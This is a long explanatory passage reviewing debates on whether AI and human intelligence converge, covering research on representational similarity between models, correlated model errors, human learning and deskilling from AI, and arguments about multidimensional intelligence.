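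Clark's argument and the Platonic one lead to the same conclusion about today's language models but not about every machine. Under the Platonic argument, a network that learned only from radar and chemical sensors would still grow more like us as it improved, at least where its sensors and our senses pick up the same facts. Clark's argument gives no reason to expect that. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often set out to build systems that reason and perform like people. This could make the systems more human-like for reasons that have little to do with the world itself, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

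### Measuring the overlap

To test their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues scored pairs of models by how often they represent the same items as similar. The score compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. Suppose the three items nearest to "cat" are lion, tiger and dog in one model and lion, tiger and fox in the other. Two of the three match, so the overlap for "cat" is two thirds. The score is the average overlap across all the items in the test. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no item has any of the same neighbours in both.

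The score can compare a picture model with a text model if the test items are photographs with captions. The picture model receives the photographs and the text model receives the captions. The researchers then check whether the neighbours of each photograph have captions that are neighbours of its caption.

They first compared 78 vision models. Those that could handle more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from each other in various ways. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the overlap rose roughly linearly. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

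The highest score was only 0.16. Two unrelated models would share about 0.01 of their neighbours by luck (10 of the 1,023 other items), so 0.16 is far above chance. But of the ten items a picture model puts closest to a given photograph, the text model shares only one or two on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that some of the gap came from what the captions left out.

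They also cite evidence that doesn't depend on this score. Other researchers had connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small adapter, and the combined network still worked. An encoder that had learned English could even work with a decoder that had learned French. Connecting networks seems to test their compatibility more directly than counting neighbours, though an adapter can hide differences by translating between the two networks.

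### Scores that rise with the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise as models get bigger, even if the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in each representation. When a test has only about a thousand items and each model represents each item with thousands of values, some of those values will line up by chance. For unrelated models, the expected total of these chance matches grows with the product of the two widths, so doubling both widths quadruples it. Dividing by each model's own total, as the usual scores do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

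The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks give 1,600. With more pairs to choose from, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct the score, they shuffle the captions so that pictures and captions no longer match. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times on the shuffled data and find a threshold that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is the raw score minus the threshold, divided by 1 minus the threshold, so perfect agreement still scores 1. Raw scores below the threshold are set to zero.

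They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in the test at once. The correction lowered its correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because chance overlap depends on the number of neighbours and test items but barely on the width of the models.

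Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on the neighbours. But it claims much less than the Platonic hypothesis. After correcting their results, they found no agreement about how far apart even close neighbours are, and a full model of reality should presumably get distances right too.

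Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that this pattern arises because networks encode the same attributes of an object, such as being furry or having four legs, but weight them differently. Two objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in any good network, but the exact distance between them would depend on the weights. When the researchers broke the representations down into a small number of active features per item, the features often matched better across pictures and text than the original representations had. They also found that language models and text-embedding models matched more closely on common words than on rare ones, so some of the mismatch may be noise from scarce data, which more training could reduce.

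### Larger test sets

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also doubted the neighbour scores. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour for a car only because the set contains few other cars. With millions of pictures to choose from, the models might make different but reasonable choices. A vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

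When they enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap expected by chance in the larger set is less than one in a million, so the models still had something in common. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the sets grew in the same way. This comparison is the strongest part of the criticism, because it shows that models that organize their material in similar ways still agree when the test set is large.

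But when the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items, so that the number of neighbours grew with the set, the overlap between pictures and text stayed about the same. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They add that this also applies to Gröger and colleagues' result, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so that comparison was coarse too.

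They also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, some newer and stronger than any in the 2024 study. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the overlap with vision seemed to level off among the newer ones, but the trend partly continued when they ranked the models by skill at predicting text. Each comparison kept the vision model fixed, so they couldn't tell whether vision and language models that improved together would keep converging.

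Agreement between vision models and text models improved as captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. If missing information were the only problem, several paragraphs of description should have helped more. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the perceptual world of a particular species. A tick senses differences in temperature, for example, while a bat senses echoes. In their view, vision models and text models likewise have worlds that only partly overlap.

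### The replies of September and October 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on them. The difference in results might therefore come from the distances rather than the scale.

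To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. A planner who connects 1,024 villages with the shortest possible total length of road, and no loops, will need 1,023 roads. Mathematicians call this network a minimum spanning tree. You and colleagues drew such a tree for each model and counted the roads that two models shared, whatever their lengths. This overlap remained after the correction for chance and generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

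They then gave a shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. A 10% disagreement got 91% of the credit on the most lenient setting, 39% on the next and almost none on the third. The neighbour scores fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original values, and the tree scores fell by similar amounts. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened their rise with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart the items are.

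In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that the earlier studies disagree largely because they apply tests of different strictness. If two models place all items at the same distances from one another, each item must also have the same nearest neighbours in both, but models can share neighbours without sharing distances. Huh and colleagues' claim amounts to agreement on all distances, one of the strictest tests available, but their evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the more lenient.

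Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.17, so the larger model now scores lower. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best real match. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers chose a middle or final layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence across the whole arrangement "remains open".

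That is a fair conclusion, but some of their evidence for it is weak. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend. They had also predicted that the LLaMA trend would hold if they corrected each pair of layers before picking the best pair, but the trend reversed.

They also responded to the other two studies. In their own tests, doubling the number of items while still counting ten neighbours cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third. It cut the overlap between two vision models by about 14%, and between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points by less than 1%. They attribute at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported to the finer scale of the test. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set in order to test at a finer scale, so the disagreement is about what the collapse means.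 Failing a finer test has to count against the claim that the models are reaching the same representation.

A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the local measure it was meant to go beyond. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number increased with model size.

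Huh and colleagues trim extreme activity values before comparing models, a step that sounds trivial. Shi and colleagues' most worrying result came from skipping it. When they compared a middle layer of the BLOOMZ language models with vision models without trimming, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA also reversed. This is only one model family at one depth, but neighbour overlap was the measure whose trend had held up after the earlier correction.

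The groups all find that picture models and text models share more structure than chance would produce, but they disagree, mainly about how to describe it. Gröger and colleagues call it convergence on neighbours, You and colleagues call it convergence on relations at every scale, and Koepke and colleagues call it overlap between two differently organized worlds. Shi and colleagues think the stricter claim is still unsettled. The evidence supports the idea that learning about the same world leads networks to similar broad categories, but so far it doesn't show that they are converging on a single way of representing it.

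Some philosophical critics doubt that even complete agreement between networks would show that their representations are converging to reality, as Huh and colleagues claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the reality they describe is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This is partly a complaint about wording, since representations can become more accurate, as maps do, without becoming the thing they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations, because networks that learned the same accidental pattern would match just as well as networks that had learned something true.

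### Models that resemble one another

Nearly all of this evidence compares machines with machines, but the question is whether machines are becoming more like people. Models can become more like each other while becoming less like us. For example, two models might each share three of their ten nearest neighbours with a typical person and four with each other, while their successors share two with the person and seven with each other.

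Shared mistakes are better evidence of likeness than shared right answers, as with the picture classifiers in the first section. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The study covered 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, and found substantial agreement.

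Unsurprisingly, two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on the same language model as the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99.8% of such questions, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, especially when both models were accurate. This fits the Platonic prediction that strong models are alike, although the similarity here was in their mistakes about the world.

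Other tests also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested answered the same 160 questions wrongly, out of more than 12,000. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

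The Colombian study also shows that such likeness makes a majority vote less accurate. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. The study's 15 models voted correctly 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

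These results don't show whether the models erred as people do. A wrong option may attract both models and people, especially since examiners often write such options to mislead students. That would support Clark's argument. But the models may also have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, or the answer key may be wrong. In either case, their agreement would not be evidence that they think like people. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to give people the same questions and check whether they choose the same wrong options.

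The argument from hard tasks has a similar gap. Huh and colleagues say networks resemble brains in some respects because both have to recognize objects and make sense of sentences. But a brain also has to run a body on very little energy and learn from far fewer examples than a language model gets. Those demands also limit which solutions a brain can use, and may lead it to different ones. Only direct comparisons with primate vision, human readers and brain scans can show whether our brains also use the solution that networks share.

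## The case that people will change along with their machines

People change too, but the four-skill example and the argument from a shared world both leave this out. The example keeps the adult's score at 100 in every skill however long the machine improves, and the argument is only about what networks learn. Some writers expect us to merge with our machines, or to engineer cleverer children who can keep up with them. Researchers have measured smaller changes in how people play, talk and work.

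### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merging with machines. He expects tiny devices in the bloodstream to start connecting people's brains to outside computers in the 2030s, so that some of a person's thinking would happen outside the skull. He has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity" in 2045, and he expects merging to have enormously multiplied people's intelligence by then.

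Zhao (2026) argues in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* that people can merge with machines without implants. On this view, software becomes part of someone's mind when it meets three conditions. The software and its user must adapt to each other over a sustained period (Zhao suggests at least six months). The software must do some mental job about as well as the person did, including in new situations. And it must take part in the person's life, for example by sending emails and approving requests, rather than just predicting what the person would do.

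Zhao gives no date for this and concedes that most of the personal profiles people now write for their AI agents are static descriptions. The argument also depends on functionalism, the view that a process is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of, so anyone who rejects functionalism will see only a person with a very good assistant.

A person who merged with a machine could match a machine's level because part of that person would be a machine. But suppose the brain and the machine contribute equally at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every year, as in the four-skill example, while the brain's stays the same. After ten years the brain contributes less than 0.1% of the total. Whether people have kept up or been replaced depends on what we count as the person, much as the AI effect depends on what we count as intelligence.

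### Engineering cleverer people

In the Nautilus article *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu expects people to advance by changing their genes. Thousands of places in the genome each affect cognitive ability slightly. Parents using in vitro fertilization can already choose between embryos based on their DNA, and gene-editing tools such as CRISPR may later let doctors change the DNA directly. Hsu estimates that improving every relevant place would add very roughly 100 standard deviations, giving an IQ of over 1,000. He thinks this process will probably have begun by 2050. He also hopes for a feedback loop, with cleverer people inventing better learning algorithms that help improve human DNA further.

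The estimate assumes that thousands of small effects would keep adding up far beyond the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, since IQ tests rank people against one another.

Hsu acknowledges the objection that biology changes far more slowly than software. He replies that genomics will speed up biological change, and that ethics will slow down work on machines once they reach human level, because rebooting a being with memories is not like rebooting an operating system. But ethical objections apply at least as strongly to editing embryos, and faster genomics doesn't shorten childhood. If doctors edited the first embryos this year, the resulting people would turn 25 in about 2052. By comparison, GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Kurzweil's proposal is less vulnerable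 to this objection, because the machine part of a merged person could improve as fast as any other software.

Hsu expected machines to improve more slowly than they have. The Nautilus essay cites a poll in which experts predicted human-level machines around 2050 and superhuman ones less than 30 years later. He also found it hard to imagine researchers systematically improving networks they didn't understand, which was one reason he thought we would need cleverer researchers. Engineers have since improved such networks a great deal while understanding them poorly, so it seems machines can improve without cleverer researchers. Even Hsu predicts that ordinary people will rapidly lose the ability to follow what is going on, and he thinks machines may eventually surpass enhanced people too.

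### Learning from a stronger player

People can learn much faster than they can change their genes, and professional Go players have left an unusually good record of such learning. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, who said afterwards that it made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. By 2017 there were other superhuman programs.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, they had the superhuman program KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate both moves' chances of winning. The player's score is 100 minus the gap between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of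 the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

The scores hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, a player's first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterward, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6, narrowing the gap to 0.1. Even small gains per move can add up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

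Players seem to have learned something general about good play, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorization in several ways. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better after 2016. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also got better at answering opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Comparing play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes, but it would be quite a coincidence if something else had ended 66 years of flat performance at that moment.

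In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people ideas that perhaps only a machine had. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to particular plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn to use. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four top grandmasters.

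In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook to continue their attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters chose moves like them more often. Some of the improvement could have come from practice with the puzzles, and the study had only four players. Still, if the result holds up, this kind of learning brings people closer to machines in both senses. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so a player who chooses its moves more often should usually play better as well as more like the machine.

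### Borrowing a chatbot's words

People also pick up habits from machines without trying to. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" much more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, checked whether the word had spread into speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's sentence. They used a classifier to find 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation, totaling 737,083 hours, and calculated the share of episodes containing the word each month. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that had followed the same trend as "delve" before the chatbot's release in November 2022.

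In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts but fell slightly in sports ones. But in the latest months of the data, the word was 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 30% below it in business. By then many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and GPT-5 no longer favoured it nearly as much. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than before. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13 of them.

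Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17%. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. A short conversation can therefore change someone's choice of words, at least for a few minutes. People pick up words from one another in the same way, so a chatbot may have no more influence than a person, except that it talks to more people.

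### Losing skill to AI

Machines can also make people worse at their work. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can help to spot them. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists who had worked with such help for 12 weeks. When they went back to working without it, their detection rate was 21% lower than before they had used AI. For a doctor who used to find adenomas in 28 patients out of 100, that would mean finding them in about 22. This too is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, might explain part of the fall.

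An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students gives better evidence about cause, because the kind of help they got was randomly assigned. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later closed-book exam. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers gained even more during practice and did not do significantly worse in the exam.

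This may explain why the Go players improved while the endoscopists got worse. A professional Go player can study with a program but has to play the match alone, and so still makes every decision. The endoscopists used the AI during procedures.

### A model of skill and reliance

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a loss of skill could spread through a population. The model tracks the share of people who use AI for a task and each person's unaided skill at that task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

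1. Each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone pays an amount equal to the person's skill. Working with AI pays a fixed benefit minus 0.25 times the share of people who use it, because AI-assisted work tends to be similar and loses value as more people produce it.
2. Practice changes skill. The skill of people who work alone rises towards 1, while the skill of AI users falls towards 0.
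3. People compare their pay with someone else's and tend to copy whichever way of working pays more. A few switch at random.
4. The new share of AI users and the new skills determine what each way of working pays next, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the fixed benefit of AI is 0.6. If 40% of people use it and their skills have had time to adjust, the average skill is 0.6. Working alone then yields 0.6 on average, while using AI yields 0.5 (0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4), so people go back to working alone and their skills recover. If 70% use AI, the average skill is 0.3 and using AI yields 0.425, so more people take it up and skill falls further. If we ignore random switching and differences between people, the tipping point comes when about 53% of people use AI.

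The loss is hard to reverse. If few people use AI at first and its benefit slowly grows, little changes until the benefit reaches about 0.925. Then most people switch to AI and average skill collapses. If the benefit later shrank, people would not switch back at 0.925, because few could still do the work well alone. They would keep using AI until the benefit had fallen to about 0.325.

That version treats everyone who works alone as having the average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 separate people, those who worked alone stayed more skilled than the rest, so they had less reason to switch. The effect grows the longer people keep to one way of working. If they typically do so for about as long as skills take to change, the two thresholds become 0.96 and 0.79, and the loss is easier to undo. If they do so for much longer, the tipping point disappears, but the population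 splits into experts and people who can do little without AI.

Most of the model's numbers are assumptions that Frigerio and colleagues chose to illustrate the mechanism, including the benefit of AI, the penalty for similar work and the rate of random switching. There is some evidence for the speed of forgetting, since earlier research suggests that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks or months. The model also assumes that the AI's abilities stay fixed and that people regain a skill as quickly as they lost it.

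The model assumes that AI users eventually lose all their skill, but in its simpler version there is no tipping point if they keep about three quarters of it. The endoscopists still had 79% of their earlier detection rate after 12 weeks. If their decline stopped there, and if detection rates are a fair measure of skill, they would be just above that level, but nobody knows whether it would stop. The model also can't account for the Go players, because it doesn't allow using AI to improve anyone's skill.

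Jolakoski and colleagues assume that AI can improve human abilities as well as weaken them, and that the limit on machine capability depends partly on people. Their model tracks two human abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, which help sustain each other. In one set of scenarios, AI weakens reasoning directly but strengthens the process by which reasoning builds knowledge. Each effect is measured as a fraction of the normal strength of the process it changes. If the help is smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge grows while reasoning declines, and above 1.89 both grow. But they tried different strengths for AI's effects instead of estimating them from data, so their results don't show which outcome to expect. They also assume that machines change much faster than people.

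In simulations by Park and colleagues, human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. It barely recovers, because they assume that people need some remaining skill to relearn the rest. GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023, by their average of four professional benchmarks. They call the threshold a hypothesis that comes from the model, not an established fact. The model's match to the endoscopy data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they set the speed of forgetting to reproduce the 21% fall, and almost any model with an adjustable speed could do the same.

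### Closer in level or only in manner

People who borrow words from chatbots become a little more like them, but only superficially, and the likeness can fade quickly, as it did with "delve". AI can also make people's work more alike without changing the people. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Frigerio and colleagues describe, writers who could use AI produced short stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled one another more. The same writers might be as varied as ever when they write without AI. The change in Go goes deeper, since players gave up habits that had lasted for generations. They also left known sequences earlier, even counting only the new moves that KataGo would not have chosen, so they were not just becoming copies of KataGo.

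The only evidence that people are catching up with machines in skill comes from games. Shin and colleagues judged every move since 1950 with the same version of KataGo, and the players did get closer to its level. But Go programs may have improved more than the players did over the same years. The endoscopists' unaided skill declined, which widens the gap even if the AI doesn't improve.

Gains as small as those in Go would not delay a fast-improving machine for long. Suppose adults in the four-skill example learned enough from their robots to raise their housework score from 100 to 110. A machine whose score doubles every year would need only about seven more weeks to match them. To stay ahead permanently, people would have to keep improving as fast as the machine, but the Go players had hardly improved for 66 years before their scores rose.

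## The case that they are different kinds of intelligence

People who expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence assume that the two can be ranked. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, rejected this assumption in an April 2017 essay for the online publication Backchannel. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

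If intelligence had only one dimension, he wrote, we should be able to rank animals as different as squirrels, parrots, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent. Scientists have found many differences in how animals think, but no evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember for years exactly where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than us at most other things.

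He sees machines in the same way. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine stores billions of web pages. He also expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as they built planes with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He calls the result "alien intelligence" and thinks its strangeness will be its main benefit, because some problems may need a kind of thinking that people lack. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the same phrase because she thinks AI works through non-human mechanisms.

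A machine that thinks differently from us could still be more capable than we are. But Kelly also argues that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. But a factory owner can buy both a forklift and a lathe, so several specialized machines together could still outperform people.

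### Whether human minds are general

Kelly thinks the human mind, often treated as the model of a general intelligence, is a very specific kind that evolved to keep our species alive on this planet and sits in a corner of the space of possible minds. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

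They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a trip, crossing a room and following an abstract argument. The other is that people can specialize in whatever they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both reasons circular, because anyone who gives them is defining generality by what people can do and then finding that people have it.

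Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far humans can adapt to chess, but programs that play much better are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They argue that we don't notice how narrow our abilities are because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

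Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, since Hassabis is describing a brain with unlimited resources and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing one with a normal lifetime. The second is more relevant to a comparison with machines. But the Carlsen example also supports the view that machines will overtake us, because it shows how much better than the best human it can be possible to be.

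### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. Suppose one machine already translates well but needs a month to learn bookkeeping, while another starts with neither skill and learns each in a day. The first machine would score higher on a checklist of current skills, but the second is more adaptable.

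They prefer this measure because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills. They also see no reason to use human performance as the target. A program that learns by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them, and many valuable tasks are beyond human ability. They don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, which leaves part of the definition open.

A system that met the definition of SAI would be able to overtake people at anything, although SAI sounds like an alternative to that outcome. Engineers could train a separate copy for each job. The proposal rejects the idea that one system has to do everything and the goal of matching the human skill profile, but it doesn't give people a lasting niche. The paper's summary uses a weaker definition, in which the system need only learn to exceed us at anything *important* that we can do, so people might remain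 better at some unimportant things.

### Being ahead in every skill

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be ahead on all of them. Suppose a person scores 40 for memory, 70 for reasoning and 90 for handling objects, while a machine scores 60, 75 and 95. The machine is ahead overall, however much each skill counts. If it scored only 20 for handling objects, neither would be ahead on all three, and Kelly would be right that we couldn't say which was smarter without deciding how much each skill counts.

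*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, makes this point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit both accurately and hard. The blogger says that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because they beat him at each of those skills. He expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another.

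A reader answered that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, but that the same may not be true of intelligence. This is a fair doubt about how to score intelligence, and it also makes Kelly's prediction harder to support. If we can't list or measure the dimensions, we can't know that people will always lead in one of them.

The more skills are compared, the less likely a machine is to lead in all of them by luck. If each skill were a separate coin toss, a machine would lead in all of three skills one time in eight, and in all of ten about one time in a thousand. But a machine's skills may well improve together, in which case these odds would not apply.

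Uneven ability in machines doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at some tasks. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman expects AGI within a couple of years that is still "jagged" but can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Such a machine could be far better than people at mathematics and only slightly better at planning a holiday.

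The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adds that a machine may not need to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we let them. Like the earlier point that an AI could be dangerous without being a great composer, this makes Kelly's claim less reassuring but doesn't refute it.

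Kelly can't rule out machines overtaking people just by showing that intelligence has many dimensions. He would also have to show either that machines can't acquire some human strengths, or that improving at one skill makes a machine so much worse at others that it can't surpass people in all of them.

### Trade-offs between skills

Kelly points out that engineers can't optimize every dimension of a design at once, and he sees no reason to think minds are an exception. A mind that did everything would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well.

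To apply this rule to the three-skill example, suppose each mind has a fixed total of points, which it can move one for one between skills. The person has 200 points (40 + 70 + 90). Another mind with 200 points could not beat the person in all three skills, because any gain in one would mean a loss in another. But the machine has 230 points (60 + 75 + 95), so it can beat the person in all three. A trade-off limits what a machine can do with its own total, but that total doesn't have to equal ours. A company can buy more chips for a machine, while a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on very little energy.

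Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. For example, one forecaster might always predict that the weather will stay the same, and another that it will change. Among all logically possible weather records that begin with two dry days, a wet third day is as common as a dry one, so the two forecasters are right equally often. Real weather tends to persist, so the first forecaster does better. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that beats people at everything people do, because human tasks are a small selection of those problems and have patterns a machine can learn.

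They also cite negative transfer. When engineers train one network on several tasks, the tasks can compete for capacity or push the network's settings in opposite directions, which hurts its performance. They acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can also help each other. We would therefore need to know which human skills conflict before we could predict a lasting niche from negative transfer.

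Their practical example is AlphaFold, a program designed and trained only to predict the shapes of proteins, which set a new standard of accuracy. They expect that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it contained specialists of its own. Some large models already work this way, sending each query to a specialized subset of their parameters. Building specialists may be good engineering advice, but the example compares two machines, and a generalist that loses to AlphaFold can still beat every human biochemist.

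The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term "AI" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. This is a good reason not to add together the achievements of a chess engine, a protein model and a chatbot as though they belonged to one machine. If people have to choose the right system for each job and check its output, they still have a role, at least until a machine can do that work too.

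### Cost and bodies

Kelly argues that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. Many people expect machines to think like us because any general-purpose computer can, in principle, carry out any computation. Kelly points out that this principle assumes unlimited memory and time, whereas a real machine may have to decide whether to brake in time to avoid a crash. He adds that growing brain-like tissue would be expensive, and that the closer engineers came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to make a human instead, since that takes only nine months.

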